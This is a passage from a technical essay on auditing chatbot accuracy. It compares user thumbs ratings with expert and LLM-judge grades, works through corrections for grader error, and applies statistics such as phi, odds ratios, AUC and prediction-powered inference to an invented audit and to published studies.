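Paid crowd workers are cheaper than specialists and can agree with each other quite well. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, re-analysed SummEval, a public set of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles. Three experts in summarisation and five workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, had scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Consistency, the criterion closest to accuracy, measures whether the article supports what the summary says.

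Agreement among the crowd workers was 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Agreement among the experts was 0.41 at first and 0.71 after a second round to correct their ratings. But the crowd's median scores barely agreed with the experts'. The next table gives alpha for each criterion and includes two language models that scored the same summaries.

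| Criterion | Crowd and experts | Gemma 3 and experts | Qwen 3.5 and experts | One expert and the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Consistency | −0.35 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Fluency | −0.39 | −0.38 | −0.19 | 0.57 |
| Relevance | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

Alpha can be negative even when two sets of graders rank the summaries similarly, because it also falls when they use the scale differently. Experts gave most summaries top marks for fluency, while the crowd's most common score was 4 on every criterion. Gemma 3 had a negative alpha for fluency even though its ranking of the summaries was modestly similar to the experts'. But in an accuracy audit, graders have to mark each answer right or wrong, so a grader with the wrong threshold will misjudge some answers even if it ranks them well.

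The crowd workers also barely distinguished the four criteria, which is more worrying for an audit. Workers who liked a summary tended to score it well on everything, whereas the experts often rated one summary high on one criterion and low on another. A thumbs rating is also a general impression, so an audit that used crowd workers could find that ratings track "accuracy" when both track appeal. SummEval covers older systems and summarisation rather than question answering, so its figures won't carry over exactly, but the same risk seems likely to apply to chatbot answers.

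### Letting a language model do the grading

Both language models matched the experts on consistency far better than the crowd did, and a model can grade thousands of answers overnight. An LLM grader with web access can also look things up. For tests on public question sets, OpenAI published its procedure along with the instructions it gave the grader:

1. The grader, o3, lists the factual claims in an answer that are relevant to the question. It rewrites each as a sentence that makes sense alone.
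2. A program sends the claims in batches of ten, with the question and the full answer, to new instances of o3.
3. Each instance runs up to three web searches per claim and marks the claim true, false or unsure, with its reasoning and links to the evidence.
4. If the evidence contradicts the rewritten claim but not the original answer, the grader is not to count an error.

For the test on prompts resembling ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI used a grader with web access to look for major and minor errors. People independently checked the claims the grader had extracted and agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI says it then inspected the disagreements by hand and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people had.

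That check is weaker evidence than it sounds. The card doesn't report how many claims people checked, what expertise they had, or what share of the claims was false. If the share was like o3's 12.7%, two graders marking claims false at random at that rate would agree 78% of the time. If the sample contained more false claims, 75% agreement could be better than chance. People also saw only the claims that the grader had picked out, so the check could not reveal errors that the grader had skipped. Inspecting disagreements also can't uncover a mistake that the grader and the person both made.

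Later cards give less detail about the grading. The hallucination section in OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 consists of a test on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. The cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra use the same kind of test. It measures how often a new model makes any error in those conversations and how often it repeats the one that the user flagged. This is a good way to check whether known mistakes have gone away, but the selection favours errors that users noticed, and OpenAI warns that the results are not error rates for normal use. The hallucination sections for GPT-5.6 and Astra give no figure for agreement between the grader and people.

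Small changes in how a test is set up can also change its result. Forlini (2026) found in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that the hallucination rate in Astra's launch post went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2% within about a day. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model snapshot, surrounding software and test run. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card did not give the number of test items. A company using an LLM grader for its audit should keep the grading model, instructions and search settings the same, and regrade old answers whenever any of them changes.

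### Correcting the LLM grader's error rate

Suppose an LLM grader goes through 50,000 unrated answers and marks 17% of them wrong. To find out how far to trust that figure, the team also runs it on the 800 unrated answers that experts have graded. It accepts 646 of the 680 answers that the experts called right (95%, its sensitivity) and rejects 96 of the 120 that they called wrong (80%, its specificity). Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

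accuracy = (share marked right + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.83 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.84

The corrected error rate is 16%, close to the raw 17%. The correction matters more for a more accurate chatbot, because the grader would still reject one right answer in twenty and there would be more right answers to reject. If accuracy rose from 85% to 95%, the true error rate would fall from 15% to 5%, but the raw rate would fall only from about 16% to 9%.

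Grading 50,000 answers by machine adds little precision to the 800 expert grades. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, it reduces the margin of error only from 2.5 points to about 2.4, because the grader's own error rates are uncertain. The researchers also calculate how accurate the grader must be for the method to beat human grading with the same number of human labels. If the chatbot is 85% accurate and the grader does equally well on right and wrong answers, the grader must judge at least 91% of each correctly. None of the seven LLM judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, was good enough to beat human grading. One was good enough on an easier benchmark, and newer models may do better.

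Another method, prediction-powered inference, makes better use of the same data. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes how the team measures the machine grader's average error on the human-graded answers and subtracts it from the machine's result. In the example, the machine marked 83.75% of the 800 answers right and the experts marked 85% right, so the machine's figure was 1.25 points too low. Adding those points to the 83% from the large run gives an accuracy of 84.25%, with a margin of about 1.9 points. Without the machine, experts would have to grade roughly 1,400 answers to match that precision.

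However, this method needs the human-graded answers to have the same accuracy as the answers it is applied to. Lee and colleagues showed by simulation that it is biased otherwise, while the Rogan–Gladen correction still works as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A team could therefore get a biased result by measuring the grader's average error on disliked answers and applying it to unrated ones. The method also needs enough human grades. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) requires at least 15 before its software will report corrected results, but that is only enough for the method to work at all. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, getting the range of plausible values below ten points wide takes about 200.

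Both corrections assume that the experts are always right. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that an LLM grader's measured error rates describe its agreement with human graders, who also make mistakes. If the team knows how often its experts err, it can adjust for that too, provided that the experts and the LLM grader make their mistakes independently. Their mistakes would not be independent if the experts looked at the LLM grader's verdict before giving their own.

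### When the grader shares the chatbot's blind spots

An LLM grader may make the same factual errors as the chatbot, especially if the same company trained both on similar data. In OpenAI's tests on public question sets, o3 graded both its own answers and those of other models. Haldar and colleagues cite earlier research in which LLM judges favoured their own output. Giving the grader web access helps if the correct information is online, but not if websites repeat the same misconception.

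Some users give a thumbs-down because they know something the chatbot doesn't. If the grader doesn't know it either, the grader marks the answer as correct, and the audit of thumbs ratings records a correct complaint as a mistaken one.

In the invented sample, experts found 160 of the 400 disliked answers wrong, or 40%. Suppose an LLM grader marks 60 of those 160 as right because it makes the same error as the chatbot, and also marks 12 of the 240 right answers as wrong, the same 5% as before. It would then report that 28% of disliked answers were wrong. Correcting that figure with the error rates from the unrated answers would raise it only to 31%, because the grader detects 80% of the wrong answers in that group but only 62.5% of those in the disliked group. Correcting it with the error rates measured on disliked answers gives the true 40%.

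The grader will also understate the share of all errors that users caught if it misses a larger share of the disliked errors than of the rest. This is plausible where users have first-hand information, such as that a shop has closed or that a command doesn't exist in their version of a program. A grader from another company may repeat fewer of the chatbot's errors, but it would lack that information too. The sample contains few enough disliked answers for experts to grade them without help. An LLM grader is more useful for the unrated answers, as long as the team corrects its grades against the 800 that experts have graded.

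## Calculating the correlation and what it permits

Once the experts have finished grading, an analyst can set their grades against the clicks. In the invented audit, they found 48 errors in 400 liked answers and 160 in 400 disliked ones. Weighted to the month's 6,000 rated answers, those grades give this table:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liked | 4,224 | 576 | 4,800 |
| Disliked | 720 | 480 | 1,200 |
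| Total | 4,944 | 1,056 | 6,000 |

Disliked answers are wrong 40% of the time, compared with 12% for liked answers. But the same ratings can look useful or nearly worthless, depending on which statistic the analyst picks.

### Five statistics from one table

Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong. If a thumbs-down counts as a flag, precision is 480 out of 1,200, or 40%. Recall is the share of wrong answers that users flagged, which is 480 out of 1,056, or 45%. Across the whole log, recall is 0.3%.

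The phi coefficient is the correlation between "disliked" and "wrong". Olivier and Bell (2013), in *Effect Sizes for 2×2 Contingency Tables*, show that it equals the ordinary Pearson correlation when both variables are yes-or-no. The analyst multiplies the two cells where click and grade agree, subtracts the product of the two cells where they disagree, and divides by the square root of the four totals multiplied together:

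phi = (480 × 4,224 − 576 × 720) / √(1,056 × 4,944 × 1,200 × 4,800) = 0.29

Phi would be 1 if users disliked every wrong answer and no right one, and 0 if they disliked both equally often.

The odds ratio compares odds instead of percentages. Among disliked answers, the odds of being wrong are 480 to 720, or 0.67. Among liked answers, they are 576 to 4,224, or 0.14. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 4.9. People often confuse this with the ratio of the percentages, which is 3.3 because 40% of disliked answers are wrong, against 12% of liked ones.

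AUC is the chance that a signal ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, with ties counted as half. Among all pairs of one wrong and one right rated answer, users disliked the wrong answer and liked the right one in 38.8%, did the reverse in 7.9%, and gave both answers the same rating in the remaining 53.2%. Adding half of the ties to the 38.8% gives an AUC of 0.65, compared with 0.5 for guessing. For a yes-or-no signal, AUC equals the average of recall (45%) and the share of right answers that users didn't flag (85%).

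The next table shows how these results change if the analyst omits the weights, or counts every logged answer and treats unrated ones as not disliked.

| Statistic | Rated answers, weighted | 800 graded answers, unweighted | All 1,000,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Recall | 45% | 77% | 0.3% |
| Phi | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Odds ratio | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

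The last column has a high odds ratio but an AUC no better than guessing. *Limitations of Only Reporting the Odds Ratio* (Chatterjee, Woodruff and colleagues, 2021) uses two invented groups of patients to show how this happens. In the first, 140 of the 200 patients with a risk factor fall ill, as do 60 of the 200 without it, which gives an odds ratio of 5.44 and an AUC of 0.70. In the second, only 10 patients have the risk factor, and 7 of them fall ill. The odds ratio is still 5.44, but the AUC drops to 0.54 because most of the sick patients don't have the risk factor. Thumbs-down clicks are even rarer than the risk factor in the second group, so a company that reports only the odds ratio will make its ratings sound far better at catching errors than they are.

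Conventional labels for effect sizes don't resolve this either. Jacob Cohen's rule of thumb treats correlations of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 as small, medium and large, so a phi of 0.29 falls just short of medium. Olivier and Bell suggest thresholds of 1.22, 1.86 and 3.00 for the odds ratio, which would make 4.9 very large. They also advise against using such labels when the practical consequences are known, and an audit can calculate those consequences.

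### Why sampling changes phi but not the odds ratio

The experts graded one disliked answer in 3 but only one liked answer in 12. Compared with the log, the graded sample therefore has four times as many disliked answers for each liked one. In the odds ratio, this factor of four appears above and below the line and cancels:

odds ratio = (4 × 480 × 4,224) / (4 × 720 × 576) = 4.9

Phi also depends on how many answers are wrong overall, and extra disliked answers raise that number. The factor therefore no longer cancels, and phi comes out at 0.32 instead of 0.29. *Factoring a 2 x 2 contingency table* (Luck, 2019) gives the general rule that multiplying a row or column by a constant changes phi but not the odds ratio. Luck also points out that tables with the same odds ratio can have quite different percentages, so the odds ratio isn't enough by itself.

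The rule also holds for logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. *Ignoring Non-ignorable Missingness* derives the result for studies that sample people according to their outcome. If the analyst predicts the click from the grade, sampling by click shifts only the model's intercept, here by 1.39 (the logarithm of 4). The coefficient for a wrong answer stays at 1.59 (the logarithm of 4.9).

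Users' choice of when to click can still distort the odds ratio. Suppose users privately dislike 20% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so their opinions are unrelated to accuracy. They rate 1% of answers, except for wrong answers they dislike, which they rate 4% of the time because the error broke something they were working on. Among the resulting ratings, the odds ratio is 4. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, which *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) defines as a spurious association that comes from looking only at cases selected by a common effect of both variables. The clicks in this example would help the company find errors, but the link between ratings and accuracy would disappear if the company prompted every user for a rating.

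All of these estimates have margins of error. For the odds ratio, the standard error of its logarithm is the square root of the sum of one over each cell count, using the answers that experts actually graded:

√(1/352 + 1/48 + 1/240 + 1/160) = 0.185

The 95% range for the odds ratio is then 3.4 to 7.0. Putting the weighted counts into this formula would give 4.2 to 5.6, which is too narrow because it treats all 6,000 answers as if experts had graded them. For phi, the range is about 0.23 to 0.36. The ranges for the odds ratio and phi both assume that the answers are independent. If many users contributed more than one answer, the analyst can instead draw users at random with replacement, keep all of each drawn user's answers, and recalculate the statistic with the weights applied. After repeating this a thousand times, the analyst takes the middle 95% of the results as the range.

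### Unequal totals

Phi can reach 1 only if the number of disliked answers equals the number of wrong ones. In the example, 1,056 of the rated answers were wrong, but users disliked 1,200. Even if users had disliked every wrong answer, they would also have disliked 144 right ones, and phi would have been 0.92.

A ceiling of 0.92 hardly matters, but the ceiling drops quickly as the totals move apart. Olivier and Bell reanalysed an experiment on how closely drivers overtook a cyclist who sometimes wore a helmet. The cyclist wore the helmet for 48.8% of all passes, but only 4.7% of all passes were closer than a metre, so phi could not have exceeded about 0.23 even if every close pass had happened with the helmet on. In the full log of the invented chatbot, users disliked 1,200 answers and about 150,000 were wrong, so the ceiling is 0.08.

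Some researchers divide phi by its ceiling to make tables comparable. Here that gives 0.32 for the rated answers and 0.29 for the whole log, so the ratings look about equally good in both, although users flagged 45% of the errors in the first and 0.3% in the second. An audit shouldn't adjust for the low ceiling, because it reflects how rarely users flag answers. If they flag one answer in 800 and one in seven is wrong, the flags can't correlate strongly with the errors.

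The ceiling also makes it unwise to compare phi between products. If one chatbot has twice the error rate of another, or its button design leads to more thumbs-down clicks, their phi values will differ even if users are equally good at spotting errors. Recall and the share of correct answers that users rate thumbs-down are easier to compare, if the analyst reports both.

### Grading noise

Experts make mistakes, and random mistakes pull phi towards 0. Reliability measures how free of noise a set of grades is, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for none. The psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction in 1904 that divides the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability:

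corrected phi = 0.29 / √0.7 = 0.35

When two graders work independently and are about equally accurate, the kappa between them is a fair estimate of the reliability of one grader's verdicts. The 0.7 comes from the two graders in the earlier example, who had a kappa of 0.69. If a third grader breaks ties, the final verdicts will be more reliable than one grader's, and the true correlation will lie between 0.29 and 0.35. The analyst should calculate kappa on the rated answers with the same weights as phi, since kappa also depends on how common errors are.

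Spearman's full formula corrects for unreliability in both variables, but here it makes sense to correct only for noise in the grades. Users misclick and change their minds, and the noise this adds to their ratings is part of what the audit is meant to measure. A full correction would estimate the correlation for noise-free ratings, which the company will never have.

According to *Measured or Real?* (2026), the correction assumes that the noise averages out to zero for each item, that the errors in the two measurements are independent, and that nothing shifts all the items together. Right-or-wrong verdicts can't strictly meet the first condition, because a grader who misjudges a right answer can only call it wrong, so the errors can't cancel out. The correction still works for such verdicts if the graders' mistakes are unrelated to the clicks and to each other. But it can go badly wrong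 when the estimate of reliability is poor. In the same paper, the corrected correlation between two scores for training images came out above 1, which is impossible, in 70 of 100 image categories.

Graders who share a misconception will agree with each other and still be wrong, so kappa can overstate reliability. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the errors of nine LLM judges had an average pairwise phi of 0.39, and that the panel was worth only about two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent judges would almost never all be wrong on the same item. Human experts with different training probably share fewer errors, but any they do share will make the correction too small.

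Mistakes that depend on the click are worse, because they can push phi in either direction. If users and experts both believe a popular myth, users will dislike the right answer and experts will mark it wrong, so phi will come out too high.

If the team has an estimate of how often its experts err, it can correct the measured shares of wrong answers with the Rogan–Gladen formula from the section on grading. Suppose experts miss 10% of wrong answers and mark 3% of right ones wrong. The correction then raises the share of disliked answers that are wrong from 40% to 42.5%, lowers the share of liked answers that are wrong from 12% to 10.3%, and changes phi to 0.34.

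Grading noise also limits the correlation, since even a perfect signal could not correlate with the grades by more than the square root of their reliability. This limit helps show whether noise can explain a low correlation. In *IndicQE-APE* (2026), a benchmark for judging translations into Indian languages, one set of human ratings had a reliability of 0.534, which caps any correlation at 0.73. The automatic systems reached only 0.23, so noisy ratings could not explain most of the shortfall. In the invented audit, grades with a reliability of 0.7 would allow a phi of up to 0.84. The observed phi of 0.29 is low mainly because users like more than half of the wrong answers they rate.

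Noise sometimes explains a low correlation. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of LLM judges, workers' average ratings by occupation had a reliability of 0.093. That implies a ceiling of about 0.30 on the correlation, although the paper warns that this figure depends on assumptions and that the reliability is uncertain. An analyst with grades that noisy should improve the grading before drawing conclusions about the ratings.

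### Topic and user mix

Thumbs-down ratings can be correlated with errors even if no user notices an error. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 rated answers about tax and 1,000 about recipes. Of the tax answers, 30% are wrong, and users give 40% a thumbs-down because they find the topic irritating. Of the recipe answers, 10% are wrong and 10% get a thumbs-down. Within each topic, users are just as likely to give a thumbs-down to a right answer as to a wrong one. But if the analyst combines the topics, the odds ratio is 1.6 and phi is 0.09, because tax has both more errors and more annoyed users.

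A mix of topics can also hide a real link. In the next example, programmers are strict raters and get accurate answers, while people with health questions are trusting and get less accurate ones.

| Topic | Wrong, disliked | Wrong, liked | Right, disliked | Right, liked | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 60 | 40 | 300 | 600 | 3.0 |
| Health | 40 | 360 | 20 | 540 | 3.0 |
| Both together | 100 | 400 | 320 | 1,140 | 0.9 |

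In both topics, the odds of a thumbs-down are three times as high for a wrong answer as for a right one. In the combined table, users seem slightly more likely to dislike right answers (22%) than wrong ones (20%). This is Simpson's paradox, in which an association disappears or reverses when the analyst separates the groups. *IndicQE-APE* found something similar when it combined two datasets. Two automatic metrics correlated less with human ratings in the combined data than in either dataset alone. People rated the translations in one dataset higher on average, and the metrics scored the other dataset higher.

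The simplest remedy is to calculate the odds ratio within each topic and combine the results. Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published the usual method in 1959. For each topic, the analyst multiplies "wrong, disliked" by "right, liked" and divides by the topic's total, then does the same with the other two cells. The combined odds ratio is the sum of the first set of results divided by the sum of the second:

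(60 × 600 / 1,000 + 40 × 540 / 960) / (40 × 300 / 1,000 + 360 × 20 / 960) = 58.5 / 19.5 = 3.0

For confounding by topic mix to explain the whole phi of 0.29 in the invented audit, a topic with a fifth of the ratings would need something like 58% of its answers wrong and 65% disliked, against 8% and 9% everywhere else. The team would notice a topic that bad, but smaller differences between topics could still account for part of the 0.29.

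Users differ too. Someone who gives a thumbs-down to nearly everything and asks unusually hard questions will create a link between clicks and errors without telling right answers from wrong. There are too many users to make each one a separate stratum, so analysts use a mixed logistic model instead:

log odds of a wrong answer = a + b × disliked + topic effect + user effect

*It's Complicated* (2026), a study of AI-written feedback in a programming course, used models of this kind because each student and each exercise appeared many times in the data. The models gave each student and each exercise its own baseline, called a random intercept, and assumed that these baselines follow a bell curve. In an audit, the analyst calculates e^b to get the odds ratio for a given user and topic.

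Applying this to ratings raises two problems. One graded answer provides little information about a user, so the team needs several from each of many users, and a cap of three to five answers per user leaves barely enough. The standard model also assumes that user effects are unrelated to the clicks, and a harsh user who asks hard questions violates that assumption. Adding each user's overall share of thumbs-down clicks as another variable largely fixes this second problem. The log already contains this share, so no extra data collection is needed.

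Adjusting an odds ratio for topic can change it even when there is no confounding by topic, such as when users dislike half the answers in both an easy topic and a hard one.

| Topic | Liked answers wrong | Disliked answers wrong | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10% | 50% | 40 points | 9.0 |
| Hard | 50% | 90% | 40 points | 9.0 |
| Both together | 30% | 70% | 40 points | 5.4 |

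The topics have the same share of thumbs-down clicks, so topic can't be confounding the result, yet the odds ratio rises from 5.4 to 9.0 when the analyst separates them. Schuster, Twisk and colleagues (2021), in *Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression*, warn that many researchers treat any change of more than 10% as a sign of confounding, a rule that can mislead them in logistic regression. The difference in error rates doesn't have this problem, and stays at 40 percentage points whether or not the topics are separated. An audit should therefore report that difference alongside the odds ratio, both before and after adjusting for topic.

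A team should adjust the correlation if it wants to know whether users recognise errors. If it only wants a list of answers worth reading, it can use the raw ratings, because it doesn't need to know why disliked answers are more often wrong. But if the raw correlation comes mostly from topic, the topic labels alone would produce an equally good list and would also cover the unrated answers.

### Finding errors and noticing a decline

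In the invented audit, the ratings are most useful for finding errors to fix. To collect 100 wrong answers, an expert would have to read about 250 disliked answers or about 670 unrated ones. A thumbs-up is much weaker evidence than a thumbs-down, because 12% of liked answers are wrong and so are 15% of unrated ones. The margins of error are wide enough that there may be no difference.

Ratings are much less useful for detecting a drop in accuracy. Suppose the share of wrong answers in the log rises from 15% to 20%, a third more errors, while users react to right and wrong answers just as they did before. Disliked wrong answers rise from 480 to 639 in the month, but disliked right answers fall from 720 to 678 because there are fewer right answers to dislike. The thumbs-down share therefore rises only from 20.0% to 21.7%.

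The change is so small because users give a thumbs-down to 45% of the wrong answers they rate and 15% of the right ones. With this gap of 31 points, each extra percentage point of errors among rated answers adds only 0.31 points to the thumbs-down share.

To find out how many ratings it takes to detect such a change, the analyst can use the standard formula for comparing two groups, which Chen, Guo and Li (2026) set out in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*. It divides the sum of the two variances by the square of the difference, and multiplies the result by 7.85. That constant gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change, using a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time:

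(0.160 + 0.170) × 7.85 / 0.01732² = about 8,600 ratings before the change and 8,600 after

With a month's ratings, 6,000 on each side, the expected difference is just large enough to be statistically significant, and the company would detect it about 65% of the time. With a week's ratings, 1,400 on each side, that falls to about 20%. These figures assume that ratings are independent. If several come from each user and the design effect is 1.4, as in the earlier example, the company would need about 12,000 ratings on each side instead of 8,600.

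By the same formula, experts grading random answers would need to grade only about 900 from before the change and 900 from after. Because ratings are free, unlike expert grades, a company may still want to watch the thumbs-down share, but a steady share doesn't prove that accuracy has held up. A decline in one topic is even harder to detect. If 2% of the rated answers were about medicine doses, the company would have only about 120 ratings a month on that topic.

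The thumbs-down share can also rise when accuracy hasn't changed. It would rise by the same 1.7 points if users started disliking 16.7% of right answers instead of 14.6%, perhaps because the chatbot had become slower or more long-winded. A company that tests for a change every week will also get two or three false alarms a year from chance alone. When the share moves, the sensible response is to grade a new random sample of answers.

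### Reducing the cost of grading

Prediction-powered inference also works with thumbs ratings in place of the LLM grades used in the previous section. Suppose experts grade 400 of the rated answers, chosen at random regardless of rating, and find 19% wrong. By chance, 23% of those 400 are disliked, compared with 20% of all rated answers. Disliked answers tend to be wrong more often, so the true error rate is probably a little below 19%.

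In the original version of the method, from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023), the analyst would treat every thumbs-down as a prediction that the answer is wrong, which gives an estimate of 20% + (19% − 23%) = 16%. This estimate is unbiased, but ratings and grades disagree on 21.6% of the rated answers. With such a weak signal, the analyst would need about 49% more grades than without ratings to get the same margin of error.

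*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the signal a weight that the analyst estimates from the data. For thumbs ratings, the best weight is about the difference in error rates between disliked and liked answers, or 0.28 here:

19% + 0.28 × (20% − 23%) = 18.2%

With the best weight, the variance falls by the square of phi, which is 0.29² or about 9%. Chen and colleagues show that the number of grades needed falls by the same proportion, so the company would need about 365 grades instead of 400. They also show that when both the signal and the grade are yes-or-no, no other unbiased method can do better in large samples, so these ratings can save at most about 9% of the grading. The LLM grader in the previous section had a phi of 0.73 with the experts, enough to save slightly more than half of the grading.

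The saving depends on the square of the correlation, so the sign doesn't matter. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) note in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that even a metric that correlates negatively with human judgments can reduce the work. If users preferred wrong answers and phi were −0.29, the ratings would be just as useful for this purpose. A company could therefore use its ratings to estimate accuracy with less human annotation, even if it hasn't shown that people like accurate answers.

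Sampling answers in proportion to their numbers in the log gives the same 9% reduction in variance as prediction-powered inference, so combining the two adds nothing. If experts had graded 160 disliked and 640 liked answers, the variance would have been 9% lower than for a simple random sample of 800. The sample would already have contained the correct share of disliked answers, leaving prediction-powered inference nothing to correct. In the invented audit, experts instead graded 400 of each to learn more about the disliked answers, and so gave up the reduction from proportional sampling.

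Across all 1,000,000 answers in the log, phi is 0.024 and its square is 0.0006, so using the ratings saves less than one of the audit's 1,600 grades. The company also still has to grade unrated answers. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) compared several versions of prediction-powered inference on housing data, and all of them gave biased results when the chance of a label being missing depended on the missing value itself. Thumbs ratings have this problem if people rate an answer because it was wrong.

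## What studies that paired user ratings with expert grades found

In the invented audit, users disliked 45% of the wrong answers they rated and 15% of the right ones. Real users may be worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Several research teams have collected users' ratings and expert grades for the same chatbot answers, and most found a weak link between them or no detectable link.

The people in these studies filled in survey scales as part of an experiment or trial, rather than choosing to click a thumb while using a product. The studies can therefore show which flaws people notice, but not how well voluntary clicks track accuracy.

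### Wrong facts in search answers and physics feedback

Researchers who plant errors in answers know which ones are wrong. Łajewska, Balog and colleagues wrote right and wrong answers to ten search questions for *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (2024). One question asked where to combine mountain hiking with visits to wineries famous for Malbec. The right answer recommended Mendoza in Argentina, and the wrong one recommended Penedès in Catalonia, where wineries don't produce Malbec. Half of the answers linked to a source. In wrong answers, the link was broken or led to a page that didn't support the claim.

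In autumn 2023, 96 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each rated ten answers on four-point scales. Whether an answer was right had no significant effect on satisfaction (p = 0.306). A small experiment can produce a high p-value even when there is an effect, and the researchers had added 600 ratings to an initial 360 for that reason. With 960 ratings, about half of them for wrong answers, the result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.03. A correlation much above 0.10, such as the phi of 0.29 in the invented audit, would be hard to reconcile with the data.

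It is less clear whether the workers noticed the errors at all. The researchers write that errors had no significant effect on how correct an answer seemed, but their results table lists p = 0.014, which would be significant at their threshold of 0.05. Either the text or the table must be wrong. Even if the table is right, the correlation is only about 0.08.

The effect of an error also varied significantly from question to question, for both perceived correctness and satisfaction. Some wrong answers probably put people off, while others went unnoticed or even seemed better than the right ones. With only ten questions, a different set could have produced a different average effect.

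Physics students may have judged accuracy slightly better. In *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design*, Maus, Kieser and colleagues (2025) offered secondary-school students competing in the German Physics Olympiad feedback from GPT-4o on their solutions to up to six problems. After each problem, students could rate from 1 to 5 whether the feedback seemed factually correct. Two graders checked the feedback and found errors in 13 of 64 cases, ranging from slips in calculation to wrong physical concepts. The students' average correctness rating was 4.4.

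Some students had rated several problems, so the researchers tested only the most popular problem, which had one rating per student. The 27 students who had received correct feedback rated it 4.3 on average, and the 9 who had received incorrect feedback rated it 4.0 (p = 0.28).

The researchers used a Mann–Whitney test, whose result converts directly into an AUC. Dividing their test statistic by the number of possible pairs of one correct and one incorrect case gives:

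AUC = 148.5 / (27 × 9) = 0.61

That is close to the 0.65 in the invented audit. But with only nine incorrect cases, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8, so the students may have been fairly good at spotting errors or no better than guessing. If the real gap is 0.3 points, a study would need about 160 correct and 160 incorrect cases, according to the sample-size formula from the previous section.

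### Ratings of something other than accuracy

Both teams asked people directly how correct an answer seemed. A thumbs rating reflects the user's whole impression, which may depend mostly on things other than apparent correctness.

*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) examined chatbot answers to questions from people whose partners use phones, trackers or shared accounts to monitor or harass them. It tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, and two chatbots built for survivors of partner violence, Ruth and Aimee. Two expert researchers graded the answers for accuracy, completeness and safety, and found 86% of them imperfect in at least one respect. The study also asked 114 survivors to rate how confident they would feel following the advice and how difficult it would be to follow. Their ratings did not differ significantly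 between the answers the researchers had graded perfect and the rest.

This result is weaker evidence against user ratings than it first appears. The comparison included only 22 perfect answers, each with three or four raters, and the researchers split them further by chatbot, leaving only two from Aimee. An accurate answer could also count as imperfect because it lacked a safety warning. The survivors were judging whether they could act on the advice, which depends on their circumstances. One participant thought that getting a separate phone plan would be difficult because their spouse paid the bills, which would be a good reason to give even an accurate answer a low rating.

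The expert grades have a weakness too. To check that they were applying the rubric consistently, the two researchers both graded the same 30 answers, and they agreed that all 30 were completely accurate. In the full set, they found that 44% to 62% of answers, depending on the chatbot, were not completely accurate. The check therefore didn't test whether they would agree on answers that fell short of complete accuracy, where agreement matters most. A team running an audit should include some wrong answers in its practice set.

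A study can also collect both user ratings and expert grades without showing whether they are correlated. In *Evaluating a Chatbot as a Companion for Patients With Breast Cancer*, Boie, Glastetter and colleagues (2025) had a version of GPT-4 with access to medical guidelines answer 104 questions in German. Five patient representatives found the answers clear in 427 of 499 ratings (85.6%), and one specialist rated 91 of the 104 answers correct (87.5%).

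The two percentages are similar, but they don't show whether the clear answers were the correct ones. The specialist rated all but 13 answers correct. Those 13 could have received as many as 65 of the 72 ratings in which a patient did not find an answer clear, or none of them. The specialist also judged six answers potentially harmful because their recommendations were out of date or didn't fit the context, but an outdated recommendation can still be clear. An auditor needs the rating and the grade for each answer, because the two totals aren't enough to calculate a correlation.

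A different problem arises when users supply the accuracy scores themselves. In *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, Huang, Cecil and colleagues asked 191 caregivers to rate GPT-4o's answers to questions about children's infections. Before seeing any answers, more than 80% said accuracy was of high or very high importance. They then scored each answer on eight qualities and on overall satisfaction. Each extra point for accuracy multiplied the odds of a higher satisfaction rating by 1.81, compared with 2.53 for usefulness and 2.15 for thoroughness.

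"Accuracy" in this study means how correct the answer seemed to the caregiver. The researchers deliberately left out any quality that takes medical expertise to judge, and their analysis includes no clinicians' grades. The results show that people are more satisfied with answers they believe, but not whether they are more satisfied with answers that are true.

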